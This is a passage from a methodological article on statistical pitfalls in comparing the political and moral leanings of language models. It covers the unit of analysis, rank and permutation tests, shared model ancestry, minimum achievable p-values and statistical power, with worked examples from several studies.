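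The team rescaled each set of 36 ratings to have an average of zero, so that a habit of choosing high numbers would not affect the comparison, then calculated the *cosine similarity* between each person's ratings and each model's. After this rescaling, cosine similarity equals the ordinary correlation, so it is 1 when two sets of ratings follow the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated.

Pairing 1,032 people with 20 models gives 20,640 similarity scores. The team fit a linear regression of these scores on the person's nationality, the model's country and the interaction between the two. On average, models' similarity scores were about 0.18 higher with Americans than with Chinese people. The interaction, which tests whether this gap differs between Chinese and American models, had a p-value above 0.7.

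They did the same with 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether acts such as divorce are justifiable. Five models had refused some of these questions in all 20 runs, which left eight Chinese and seven American models. The gap here was 0.30. It was 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models, a difference that was significant in the regression.

For a claim about where models come from, the sample size is the number of models, 20 (or 15), no matter how many people the team compares them with. Each model appears in 1,032 of the rows on the moral questionnaire, so if Alibaba's Qwen3 happens to be unusually close to Americans, all its rows will reflect that. The article describes plain linear regressions and does not mention *random effects*, terms that let individual people and models differ from the rest of their group. The criticism that follows does not apply if the fuller analyses in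 the online supplement include suitable random effects. These would have to let both a model's average similarity and the size of the gap between Chinese people and Americans vary from model to model.

A simpler analysis avoids the problem by giving each model one number, its average similarity to Chinese people minus its average similarity to Americans. A test such as Mann–Whitney, described in the next section, then compares the ten numbers from one group of models with the ten from the other. The size of the difference between the groups is the same as in the regression, and only the uncertainty changes.

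The choice of observation can change the p-value greatly, as this invented example shows. Suppose the ten Chinese models average −0.15 on this measure and the ten American models −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between models within each group. The difference is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.036, so the p-value from an ordinary *t*-test is about 0.18. Now suppose someone instead treats the 20,640 pairs as independent observations, and the similarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error falls to 0.008, the difference is six times its standard error, and the p-value is about two in a billion.

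The real study's main finding still holds when each company counts as one observation. All 20 models were closer to Americans, and they came from 11 companies. If each company's models were equally likely to fall on either side, all 11 companies would fall on the same side only about once in a thousand times. The moral questionnaire showed no difference between Chinese and American models, and that result also holds, because a correct analysis would almost certainly widen the uncertainty. But a comparison with ten models a side could easily miss a moderate difference.

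The difference of 0.03 on the World Values Survey is doubtful. In a comparison of eight models with seven, it would be significant only if the standard deviation among models from the same country were below about 0.03. Haslett and colleagues show the individual models' results only in a chart, so readers cannot check this precisely.

Another of their results looks even weaker. When the team added the prompt's language and an assigned nationality to the analysis, the moral questionnaire showed a small effect of the model's country (p = 0.0012). That regression has 123,840 rows, and the effect is 0.004 with a standard error of 0.001. Given how the team coded the variables, this corresponds to a difference of 0.008 between the two groups of models. To detect that with ten models per group, the models' scores within each country would have to be almost identical, with a standard deviation below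 about 0.01. The team suggests that the effect was absent from the first analysis because the assigned nationalities changed the models' behaviour, but chance differences among the 20 models could also explain the result.

Another complication for the main finding is that, on the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese response was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. This could happen if Chinese participants disagreed more among themselves, since any fixed pattern of answers would then fit them less well. The team checked for this and found that the gap in similarity was substantially larger for each of the 20 models than for the average Chinese response, so disagreement among Chinese participants can't explain the whole result.

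The size of the gap can also depend on the choice of items. Removing the six items on care would shrink the gap on the moral questionnaire by about a third, because Americans and models rated care very highly and Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. A gap also appeared in the World Values Survey, which asks quite different questions, and this is better evidence for the gap than another thousand participants would have been.

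### A size effect from 13 models

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's size affects its moral reasoning. It used Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through following social rules (stage 4) to following universal principles (stage 6). Thirteen models answered six dilemmas under three kinds of prompt, and a judging model assigned a stage to the reasoning. Nearly all the answers were at stage 5 or 6.

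The 13 models, six dilemmas and three prompts give 234 scores. The team grouped the models as small, medium or large and ran an analysis of variance on all 234 scores. The *F* statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 6.05 (p = 0.003). The team concluded that size had a statistically significant but small effect.

Size is a property of the model, however, and each model contributed 18 scores. The test can be repeated with one average per model. The paper does not list which models are in each group, but its ordering of the models by size implies the grouping below. This grouping also reproduces the published *F* of 6.05, so it is very probably correct.

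| Size group | Average stage of each model | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5.00, 5.17, 5.33, 5.50 | 5.25 |
| Medium | 5.22, 5.22, 5.28, 5.67 | 5.35 |
| Large | 5.22, 5.33, 5.50, 5.56, 6.00 | 5.52 |

With these 13 numbers, *F* falls from 6.05 to 1.37 and the p-value rises from 0.003 to 0.30. The group averages are the same as before, but differences this large would now be unsurprising if model size had no effect. Adjusting for the design effect gives nearly the same *F*. Two scores from the same model correlate at only about 0.2, but each model has 18 scores, so the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 17, or 4.4, and 6.05 divided by 4.4 is about 1.4.

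Size may still have an effect, since a test on 13 models would probably miss a modest one. Kasat's team also correlated size with average stage across models, which does use the model as the unit, and found a correlation of 0.52. They report a p-value below 0.05, but with 13 models that is true only of a one-sided test, and the two-sided value is about 0.07. The gap between the large and medium groups also depends heavily on one model, Qwen3-235B, which scored 6.00. Without it, the large group's average would be 5.40, barely above the medium group's.

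A better design would compare large and small models from the same developer, since they share much of their training. The study includes four developers with models of different sizes. The largest model scored higher than the smallest by 0.67 at Alibaba and 0.06 at Anthropic. At Meta the two were equal, and at OpenAI the larger model scored 0.06 lower. Some of these sizes are estimates, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish them all. Only Alibaba's models show a clear difference, and its largest model was also trained to reason before answering, which may explain the difference.

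Researchers can compare models of different sizes within each developer, but they can't use this design for country of origin, because all of a company's models usually come from the same country. A second model from the same developer therefore adds much less to a comparison of countries. Didenko's team cites a general rule from econometrics that how to group the data depends on how the researcher sampled the units and how the feature of interest is distributed among them.

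Clustering standard errors by model is not a complete remedy either, because they tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 models. According to Didenko and colleagues, with 11 to 20 models, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

### Models with common ancestors

Even one number per model may overstate the evidence, because models are not independent. Many developers start from a *base model* that someone else trained and train it further. Developers also use the same web pages, about half of which are in English by one estimate that Haslett's team cites. Some train a model on another model's answers (*distillation*), as OpenAI has alleged DeepSeek did with GPT models. Models from the same company also usually get similar training in how to answer sensitive questions.

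Researchers can detect a shared base model from the *weights*, the numbers that a network learns in training. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that shuffling the units inside a network's layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. Training begins from random numbers, so the seventh unit in one model has no particular resemblance to the seventh unit in a separately trained model. Further training of an existing model changes the numbers but leaves the units in their places.

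The test matches each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. If the models are independent, the matched positions are random, so the test gives a valid p-value. Zhu's team tried it on 21 models from six families, all with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. It still worked on Llemma, a mathematical model made by training an earlier model on another 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2. A developer could defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units, so the team built a second one that still works after shuffling and can trace individual layers.

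An auditor can't reliably identify related models by looking for similar answers or scores. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but the original Llama, which Meta trained separately from scratch, was closer to Llama 2 in its next-token predictions than Code Llama was. For most leading commercial models, the auditor can't compare weights either, because they are secret.

Passing the test also doesn't make two models independent observations of a political leaning, although failing it can show that they shouldn't be counted separately. Zhu and colleagues define models as independent if they started from separate random numbers. By that definition, two models trained on exactly the same data can be independent, and so can a model and another distilled from it. In one of their experiments, they trained two models on the same data from different random numbers, and the test correctly found no shared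 descent. Those two models would probably still give very similar answers about immigration.

Shared descent can make a sample of models effectively much smaller. Suppose the 21 models' political-leaning scores correlated at 0.8 within families and not at all between them. The simple average of the 21 scores would be as uncertain as an average of only 3.4 independent models, because the largest family dominates it. Averaging within each family first, and then across the six families, would be equivalent to averaging at least six independent models.

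The same reasoning reduces the number of independent observations in the Haslett sample. Its ten American models come from four companies: three each from Anthropic and OpenAI, two each from Google and Meta. The ten Chinese models come from seven. (The study lists Baichuan2 under Baidu, but Baichuan is a separate company.) A cautious comparison would average the models within each company and compare the seven Chinese averages with the four American ones. This is too cautious if a company's models differ a lot, as Alibaba's did in the study of moral reasoning, where they had both the highest and lowest scores. Reporting the comparison both ways would show whether the conclusion depends on averaging by company.

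Influences that cross national borders make Chinese and American models more alike, so they cannot create a false difference between the two groups. But if Chinese developers train on English web pages and on the answers of American models, the agreement of all 20 models is weaker evidence about models in general, because it may have a single common cause. Adding a model trained mostly on Chinese text, with no answers from American models, would test that explanation better than adding ten more models like the current ones.

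## Rank and permutation tests for comparing models

Once a researcher has chosen the unit of analysis, each unit has one score, such as an economic score for each of eight models. Many studies of models' leanings compare groups of these scores with a *rank test*, which replaces the scores with their order from lowest to highest and ignores how far apart they are.

One reason to use a rank test is that questionnaire answers have an order but no fixed spacing. Suppose ten American models all answer "agree" to a statement about rent control, while five of ten Chinese models answer "strongly agree" and five answer "disagree". If the researcher codes the four options as 1 to 4, both groups average 3. With the codes −2, −1, +1 and +2, which Törnberg and Schimmel used, the American models average 1 and the Chinese models 0.5. The result of comparing averages therefore depends on a fairly arbitrary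 choice of codes. The order of the answers is the same under both codes, which is why Karch, writing about statistics in psychology, considers a rank test more suitable for such data.

Rank tests also limit the influence of one extreme score, and they can give exact p-values for small groups without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. They still assume that observations are independent, so 20 answers from one model count as one observation when comparing kinds of model.

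The right test depends on the number of groups and on whether the scores are paired:

| Comparison | Rank test | Counterpart that uses the actual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups, such as Chinese and American models | Mann–Whitney | *t*-test |
| Two models on the same items | Wilcoxon signed-rank | Paired *t*-test |
| Three or more separate groups | Kruskal–Wallis | One-way analysis of variance |
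| Three or more models on the same items | Friedman | Repeated-measures analysis of variance |

The recommendations for paired data are standard in machine learning. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the signed-rank test for comparing two programs on many data sets and the Friedman test for comparing more than two.

### Eight scores and 70 ways to divide them

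All four rank tests are versions of the *permutation test*. Suppose four models of kind A and four of kind B have these economic scores, where lower numbers are further left:

- A: −6.1, −5.4, −4.8, −3.9
- B: −4.5, −3.1, −2.7, −1.2

The A models average −5.05 and the B models −2.875, a difference of about 2.2 points. If the kind of model made no difference, any four of the eight scores would have been equally likely to carry the label A. There are 70 ways to choose four scores out of eight. The researcher calculates the difference between the averages for each of the 70 and counts how many are at least as large as the observed difference, in either direction. Four are, including the observed one, so the p-value is 4/70, or about 0.057.

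This p-value is exact because it comes from counting every possible rearrangement. The number of rearrangements grows quickly with group size, reaching about 138 billion for two groups of 20 models. When there are too many to count, researchers use a random sample of perhaps 9,999 and add the observed arrangement to the count.

The shuffling in a permutation test has to match the study's design. If two models answered the same items, the researcher swaps their scores within each item, because one model's answer about abortion is not interchangeable with the other's answer about taxes.

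### The Mann–Whitney test

The *Mann–Whitney test* is a permutation test on ranks for two separate groups. Here are the eight scores in order:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −6.1 | −5.4 | −4.8 | −4.5 | −3.9 | −3.1 | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| Kind | A | A | A | B | A | B | B | B |

The ranks of the A models add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 11. The lowest possible total for four models is 10, so the test statistic *U* is 11 − 10 = 1. In general, *U* = *R* − *n*(*n* + 1)/2, where *R* is the group's rank total and *n* is its size.

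*U* also has a simpler meaning. Each A model can be paired with each B model, which makes 16 pairs, and *U* is the number of pairs in which the A model has the higher score. The only such pair is −3.9 and −4.5. The A model is lower in the other 15. (A tie would count as half.)

Two of the 70 possible arrangements give a *U* of 1 or less, and two more are equally extreme in the other direction, so the exact two-sided p-value is again 4/70, or 0.057. The Mann–Whitney test agrees with the permutation test on averages here because the same four arrangements are the most extreme on both measures, but the two tests can differ on other data.

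Frank Wilcoxon published the test in 1945 using rank totals, so it is also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. According to Significance's *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path*, Henry Mann and Donald Whitney defined *U* two years later and showed that its distribution quickly approaches a bell curve as samples grow. Software often uses that curve to approximate the p-value. For these eight scores, the plain approximation gives 0.043, below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but the exact value is above it. With groups this small, a researcher should set the software to compute the exact value.

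*Cliff's delta* measures the size of the difference as the share of pairs in which A is lower minus the share in which A is higher, which here is 15/16 − 1/16, or 0.875. (Some software would report −0.875, depending on which group comes first.) Delta is 0 when neither group tends to score higher, and 1 when every A model scores below every B model. The difference can also be expressed in points, as the median of the 16 differences between an A score and a B score, which puts the A models 2.2 points to the left. A delta of 0.875 is a very large effect, so the p-value of 0.057 is no reason to conclude that the two kinds of model are alike.

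### Two models on the same items

For paired scores, the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* uses the difference between the two models on each item. Suppose two models have a score on each of eight topics, and subtracting model B's score from model A's gives

−2.4, −1.9, −1.5, −1.1, −0.8, +0.5, −0.4, −0.2.

The researcher ranks the differences by size, ignoring the signs, so 0.2 gets rank 1 and 2.4 gets rank 8. The researcher then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. The only positive difference has rank 3, so the totals are 3 for the positive differences and 33 for the negative ones.

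If the models had the same leaning, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The eight signs can fall in 256 ways, and ten of these give rank totals at least as unequal as 3 and 33, so the p-value is 10/256, or 0.039. The *sign test* is cruder and counts only how many differences are negative. At least seven of the eight signs match in 18 of the 256 patterns, so its p-value is 0.070. The signed-rank test gives a lower p-value because it also takes size into account, and the one difference with the opposite sign is small.

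The signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, which assumes that sizes are comparable, so the choice of codes matters again when the data are single answers on a four-option scale. With codes of 1 to 4, moving from "disagree" to "agree" counts the same as moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". With codes of −2, −1, +1 and +2, it counts twice as much. The sign test gives the same result under either coding. Two models will also often choose the same option, and the usual version of the signed-rank test drops those items, so a 62-item questionnaire may leave far fewer than 62 differences to rank.

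### Three or more groups

The *Kruskal–Wallis test* extends the Mann–Whitney test to three or more separate groups, and XYZ Homework's *Rank Randomization Two or More Conditions* describes it as a rank-randomization test, meaning a permutation test on ranks. Its statistic is

*H* = 12/(*N*(*N* + 1)) × Σ(*Tᵢ*²/*nᵢ*) − 3(*N* + 1),

where *N* is the total number of scores, *Tᵢ* is the rank total of group *i* and *nᵢ* is its size. *H* is near zero when the groups have similar average ranks, and it grows as they separate.

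Suppose we add four models of kind C, with scores of −2.2, −0.8, 0.3 and 1.6, to the eight above. Ranking all 12 together gives rank totals of 11 for A, 26 for B and 41 for C. The sum of *Tᵢ*²/*nᵢ* is (121 + 676 + 1,681)/4, or 619.5, and *H* is 619.5/13 − 39, or 8.65.

Software usually converts *H* to a p-value with the chi-square distribution, using one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups, which gives 0.013 here. The exact p-value is 0.0014, because only 48 of the 34,650 ways to divide 12 scores into three labelled groups of four produce an *H* at least this large. McDonald (2014) warns in *Kruskal–Wallis test*, a chapter of a statistics handbook for biologists, that the approximation is poor with fewer than five scores per group. Here it gives a p-value about nine times too large, whereas the approximation for the eight scores gave one that was too small.

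When three or more models answer the same items, the *Friedman test* ranks the models separately within each item, which removes differences between items. Suppose three models answer four items, and rank 1 is the furthest left:

| Item | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Healthcare | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Policing | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Abortion | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 11 |

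With *n* items, *k* models and a rank total *Rⱼ* for each model, the statistic is

*Q* = 12/(*nk*(*k* + 1)) × Σ*Rⱼ*² − 3*n*(*k* + 1).

Here the squared totals sum to 25 + 64 + 121, or 210, and *Q* is 12/48 × 210 − 48, or 4.5. If the models had the same leaning, all six orders would be equally likely on every item, which makes 6⁴, or 1,296, possible tables. *Q* is at least 4.5 in 162 of them, so the exact p-value is 0.125.

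The chi-square approximation gives 0.105. StatsDirect's *Friedman and Cochran Q Tests* recommends converting *Q* to an *F* statistic for a better approximation, but here that gives 0.084, which is further from the exact value. Both approximations are meant for tables with more items.

Dividing *Q* by its maximum, *n*(*k* − 1), gives an effect size called *Kendall's W*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistent the models' order is across items. In this example, *W* is 4.5/8, or 0.56.

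A significant Kruskal–Wallis or Friedman result shows that the groups or models are not all alike, but not which ones differ. Researchers usually follow it with pairwise comparisons, which need a correction for the number of tests.

### Why these are not tests of medians

Hart (2001), in *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians*, says that differences in spread, as well as in medians, can affect the Mann–Whitney and Kruskal–Wallis tests. Many textbooks and papers describe these tests as comparisons of medians, which Hart says is not strictly true.

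The Mann–Whitney test can find a difference between two groups with the same median, as an example from UCLA OARC, a research-computing office at the University of California, Los Angeles, shows. One group has 20 scores each of −2, 0 and 5, and the other has 20 each of −1, 0 and 10. Both medians are 0, but the test gives a p-value of 0.031. When each score in one group is compared with each score in the other, there are nine equally common combinations. The second group is higher in five, lower in three and tied in one, so Cliff's delta is 2/9, or about 0.22. If these were compass scores, the second group would tend to be further right despite having the same median.

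McDonald constructed a similar case for the Kruskal–Wallis test, with three groups of 18 numbers. All three groups have a mean of 43.5 and a median of 27.5, but their average ranks are 34.6, 27.5 and 20.4, and the p-value is 0.025. A paper that reports a significant result and then lists the medians or means may therefore be describing a difference other than the one tested.

The claim about medians is correct if the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that one is shifted along the scale. Such a shift is rarely plausible on a bounded scale. If some models in both groups answer "strongly disagree", the lowest option, neither group's scores can be the other's shifted one step down.

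Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that another common description of the Mann–Whitney test, that it compares whole distributions, is too broad. The test concerns the probability that a randomly chosen score from one group is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other. It can detect a difference only if that probability, with ties counted as half, is not 0.5. Suppose one model gives moderate answers on every issue, while another is far left on half of them and far right on the rest. The distributions are very different, but neither model tends to score higher, so a rank test will usually find no difference, however many items they answer.

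Unequal spread can also cause false positives, because the p-value is still calculated by assuming that the labels are interchangeable. Suppose 20 small models all score very close to zero, and five large models each score far from zero, with an equal chance of being on the left or the right. Neither size tends to score higher, but the Mann–Whitney test gives a p-value below 0.05 whenever at least four of the large models fall on the same side, which has a 12 in 32 chance of happening. The test would therefore wrongly find that one size leans further left 37.5% of the time, instead of 5%. This example is extreme, and the problem is much milder when the groups are equal in size. The *Brunner–Munzel test* is a variant that allows for unequal spread, but its standard version needs larger groups than many comparisons of models have.

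Pairwise comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose model A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, model B 1, 6 or 8, and model C 3, 5 or 7. A scores higher than B in five of the nine combinations, B higher than C in five of nine, and C higher than A in five of nine. With enough data, all three differences would be significant, even though each model averages 5, and no left-to-right order of the models would fit all three results. A researcher who wants a ranking should therefore also report the averages or the full distributions.

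### Fourteen languages and one model

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* shows how much a rank test depends on what counts as an observation. The study tested seven open models with the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, using 11 wordings of the instruction. Comparing the economic scores of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B across languages, it reports a Kruskal–Wallis *H* of 95.4 and a p-value of about 1 in 80 trillion. If language had no effect, *H* would average 13.

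Each observation was this one model's economic score on the whole questionnaire, under one wording in one language, for a total of 154 scores in 14 groups of 11. Dividing *H* by 153, one less than the number of scores, gives 62% as the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups. This is strong evidence that this model's score depends much more on the language than on small changes to the wording of the instruction.

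The result is weaker evidence for broader claims, because it comes from one model, one translation of the questionnaire into each language and one set of propositions. The same test showed differences between languages in all six of the study's other models. This is better evidence that the effect is common among open models, although the seven models come from only three developers.

The same 11 wordings were also translated into every language, so the scores are paired and the Friedman test would have suited the design better. Ignoring the pairing usually makes a test less sensitive, so it is unlikely to have created this result. The team chose its test because the scores were not normally distributed and their spread varied between languages. A rank test helps with the first problem, but McDonald points out that when the spread varies, it is no better than ordinary analysis of variance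 and may be worse. Here the groups are equal in size and *H* is very large, so unequal spread probably doesn't change the conclusion.

Weeber and colleagues used the same test to compare languages within individual models, but each observation was the model's average response to one statement across many prompt wordings. A difference between languages then had to stand out from the variation between statements, which is much larger than the variation between near-identical instructions. Only three of the six models showed significant differences, on environmental protection and the welfare state.

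The Kruskal–Wallis test probably made these differences harder to find, because it treats the languages as independent groups even though the same statements appeared in each. Suppose a model's rates of agreement with six statements are 10%, 25%, 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% in English, and each rate is between 4 and 9 points higher in German. The two sets of rates overlap almost completely, so the Mann–Whitney test, which also treats them as independent groups, gives a p-value of 0.70. The signed-rank test compares the two rates for each statement and gives 0.03, because all six are higher in German. The small number of significant results in the study is therefore weak evidence that language has no effect.

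### Rank tests and tests on the actual scores

A *t*-test on the eight scores from earlier gives a p-value of 0.038, compared with 0.057 for the Mann–Whitney test. The *t*-test uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, and its p-value assumes that the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. Four scores per group are too few to check that assumption.

If the most left-wing A model had scored −9.9 instead of −6.1, the groups would be further apart on average, but the *t*-test's p-value would rise to 0.082, because one extreme score greatly increases the estimated spread. The ranks would not change, so the Mann–Whitney p-value would stay at 0.057. This stability is useful if −9.9 came from a formatting error, but it is a drawback if the score is real, because the rank test ignores how far that model is from the others.

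The choice of test usually matters less in larger samples. When scores follow a bell curve, the Mann–Whitney test needs only about 5% more data than the *t*-test to detect the same difference, and when scores are heavily skewed it can need far less. McDonald recommends the Kruskal–Wallis test only for data that are ranks to begin with, because in his simulations ordinary analysis of variance kept its false-positive rate at about 5% or slightly lower for flat, skewed and two-peaked data. But those simulations address false positives, and an extreme score can also hide a real difference, as the −9.9 did. They also don't resolve the problem that the codes for answers such as "agree" are arbitrary. The argument for ranks is therefore stronger for single answers than for a questionnaire total, which adds up dozens of them.

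Pairing the models' answers by question can matter more than the choice between ranks and scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions from an academic test. The models answered between 24% and 29% of the questions correctly. An analysis of variance that ignored which question each answer belonged to gave a p-value of 0.013. A repeated-measures version, which compares the models within each question, gave 0.0005. A political questionnaire given to six models produces data of the same form.

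The paper also reports a Friedman test as a check, with a *Q* of 22.2 and the same p-value of 0.0005. This agreement adds no evidence, because the scores are only right or wrong. When tied models share their average rank, any question that splits the six models puts the right ones exactly three places above the wrong ones, so the ranks contain the same information as the scores. Converting 22.2 to an *F* statistic gives 4.45, the same figure as in the analysis of variance. The two tests would also agree if answers were coded only as "left" or "right". Kendall's *W* is about 0.003, so the models' order was barely consistent from one question to the next, despite the very small p-value.

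### When a mixed model is better

Each of the four rank tests handles one grouping at a time. Studies of leanings often have several, such as the developer of each model and the language of each statement. A *mixed model* is a regression that can include them all. It estimates an effect, with a confidence interval, for each factor the researcher wants to compare, such as country or language, and adds random effects for individual statements or models. It can also use incomplete data, whereas the ordinary Friedman test requires every model to answer every statement.

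This flexibility makes mistakes easier. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a mixed model with a random effect for each question's subject but none for the question itself. The standard error of the difference between two language models was 1.57 percentage points, about what an unpaired analysis would give. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 from a paired test. The first version ran without any problem, even though it lost most of the benefit of using the same questions.

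An ordinary mixed model also treats the codes for answers as real quantities. The paper suggests a logistic mixed model for yes-or-no scores, and for ordered answers the equivalent is an *ordinal mixed model*. It assumes that each answer comes from an underlying position *η*, which combines the effects of the model, the statement and anything else the researcher includes. The probability of choosing option *k* or a lower one is

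1 / (1 + exp(−(*τₖ* − *η*))),

where *τₖ* is the threshold between option *k* and the next one up. The thresholds come from the data, so the researcher does not have to decide how far "agree" is from "strongly agree". Suppose the thresholds are −2, 0 and 2. The table shows how often a model at two different positions would choose each option:

| Position | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree |
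|---|---|---|---|---|
| *η* = 0.5 | 8% | 30% | 44% | 18% |
| *η* = 1.5 | 3% | 15% | 44% | 38% |

The simplest version assumes that a factor shifts the odds equally at every threshold. With only two groups and no other factors, it gives nearly the same test as Mann–Whitney. It will fit badly if one group of models avoids both extremes, because no single shift can move answers towards the middle from both sides. A researcher can check for this by comparing the predicted and actual shares of each answer.

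An ordinal mixed model is the better choice when a study has many ordered answers, several crossed factors and a fair number of models. Suppose ten Chinese and ten American models each answer 60 statements in three languages, and some answers are missing. A Mann–Whitney test on one average per model would validly test for a difference between the countries, but the averages would depend on the numbers assigned to the answers and on which statements each model skipped. The ordinal model could use all the answers and estimate the effects of country and language together. It would still need a random effect for each model, and preferably one for each developer.

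With three or four models per group, those random effects are the least reliable part of the analysis, because the regression has very few examples from which to estimate how much models of the same kind vary. The estimate may even be zero, and the analysis then treats a model's answers as if they were independent. An exact permutation test on one score per model does not need that estimate.

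## What a handful of models can show

The number of models limits how small the p-value from an exact permutation test can be. Suppose three Chinese models all score further left than three American ones. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, and in two of them one group lies entirely to the left of the other. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, however far apart the groups are. This is the smallest value possible with three models per group, so no result can be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

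### The lowest possible p-value

| Design | Possible arrangements | Most extreme arrangements | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of three | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Two groups of four | 70 | 2 | 0.029 |
| Two groups of five | 252 | 2 | 0.008 |
| Three groups of two (Kruskal–Wallis) | 90 | 6 | 0.067 |
| Five models, each under two conditions | 32 | 2 | 0.063 |
| Six models, each under two conditions | 64 | 2 | 0.031 |

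With four models in each group, a difference is significant only if every score in one group is higher than every score in the other. The eight scores in the previous section had one pair out of order, which raised the p-value to 0.057. With three groups of two, six arrangements are equally extreme, because the Kruskal–Wallis statistic doesn't depend on which group is which, and three groups can be assigned to three separated pairs in six ways.

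In the last two rows, researchers test each model twice, for example with reasoning on and off. If the change makes no difference, each model is as likely to move one way as the other, so five models can move in 2⁵, or 32, equally likely patterns. Madur's study of reasoning used five models, so even if all five had become more utilitarian, a test that counts each model as one observation could not have given a significant result.

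For the same number of models, a rank test's smallest possible p-value is higher when the groups are unequal in size. The Washington Post tested one Chinese model and five American ones, so the p-value for that comparison cannot go below 2/6, or 0.33. For its two "anti-woke" models against the other four, the minimum is 2/15, or 0.13. Correcting for several comparisons can make significance impossible in larger studies too. *LigHTS*, a laboratory study with four hydrogels per condition, notes that its minimum p-value of 0.029 can exceed 0.05 after such a correction, however large the effect.

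Software that uses the bell-curve approximation hides the limit, giving 0.0495 for three models against three with complete separation.

A *t*-test has no such limit. If three models score −5.1, −5.0 and −4.9 and three others score −4.1, −4.0 and −3.9, the *t*-test gives a p-value of 0.0003. The p-value can be this small because the test assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which makes three close scores good evidence that a fourth would be close too. That assumption may be true, but three scores per group are too few to check it.

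### Six models that all moved the same way

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether models adapt more to a conservative asker than to a progressive one. For each of their six models, they subtracted the leftward shift from the rightward shift. All six differences were positive, which was the strongest result their design allowed. The differences ranged from 0.043 to 0.088 in Wasserstein distance, with an average of 0.070.

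They then applied a *sign-flip test*. If models adapted equally to both askers, all 64 combinations of positive and negative differences would be equally likely. Only two combinations, all positive and all negative, give an average as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

The p-value would still have been 0.031 if every difference had been a hundredth of the size. If even one model had gone the other way, it would have been at least 4/64, or 0.063. The test therefore shows that the models all moved in the same direction, and readers have to judge the size of the effect from the differences themselves. The test also can't identify the cause of the asymmetry, since a ceiling on leftward movement could produce the same agreement in direction.

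Treating each model as one observation suits a claim about models in general, and the researchers gave this test priority over tests across items. But the six models come from five developers, because OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-5. If each developer counts once, the lowest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.063, so no result could have been significant at the 0.05 level.

A supporting analysis of individual questions looks much more certain, estimating the conservative asker's effect on the distance from Democrats' answers at 0.147 (95% confidence interval 0.139 to 0.155). This regression gives each language model its own starting level but assumes that the asker moves them all by the same amount. But the share of answers closer to Democrats' fell by 28 points in one model and 62 in another. The narrow interval is good evidence about these six models on similar questions, but it understates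 the uncertainty about how a seventh would respond.

### The power of ten models against ten

*Power* is the probability that a test will give a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. It depends on the size of the difference, the spread between models and the number of models.

Suppose that economic scores on the Political Compass Test have a standard deviation of 1.5 points among models from the same country, and that the true average for Chinese models is 0.75 points to the left of the American average. A researcher tests ten models from each country. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or 0.67 points. With 20 models, a difference must be about 2.1 standard errors, or 1.4 points, to be significant at the 5% level in a *t*-test. The true difference is only about half that, so the test's power, or its chance of detecting the difference, is just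 under one in five.

The power would be 56% if the true difference were 1.5 points and 80% if it were about 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.75 points, the researcher would need about 64 models from each country. Asking the same 20 models more questions would help little if most of the spread comes from real differences between them.

Low power also makes the significant results misleading. In this example, a difference usually has to be about 1.4 points or more to be significant, so the studies that reach significance are mostly those that overestimated the true difference. Their average estimate would be about 1.7 points, more than twice the true 0.75. If journals and newspapers report only the significant comparisons, the reported differences between kinds of model will be large, and later studies will tend to find smaller ones.

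Researchers can also overestimate statistical power by using the wrong estimate of variability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes a case in which a model's answers varied so little that a standard formula gave far too small a sample size for a study of people. Lin advises basing the sample size on the number of independent units rather than the raw count of answers.

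### Error bars that are too small

Many standard methods estimate the spread between units from the data and then treat the estimate as exact. This does little harm with hundreds of units. But even if the scores follow a bell curve, a researcher comparing two groups of three models will get false positives about 12% of the time, instead of 5%, if they use the usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors rather than the correct 2.78.

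More complicated methods have the same weakness, and often there is no exact cutoff to correct it. Didenko and colleagues warned that, as a result, tests on panels of 11 to 20 models can produce false positives at more than twice the stated rate. MacKinnon (2025) points out in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* that researchers cannot know when they have enough clusters (here, models), because other features of the data can matter a great deal.

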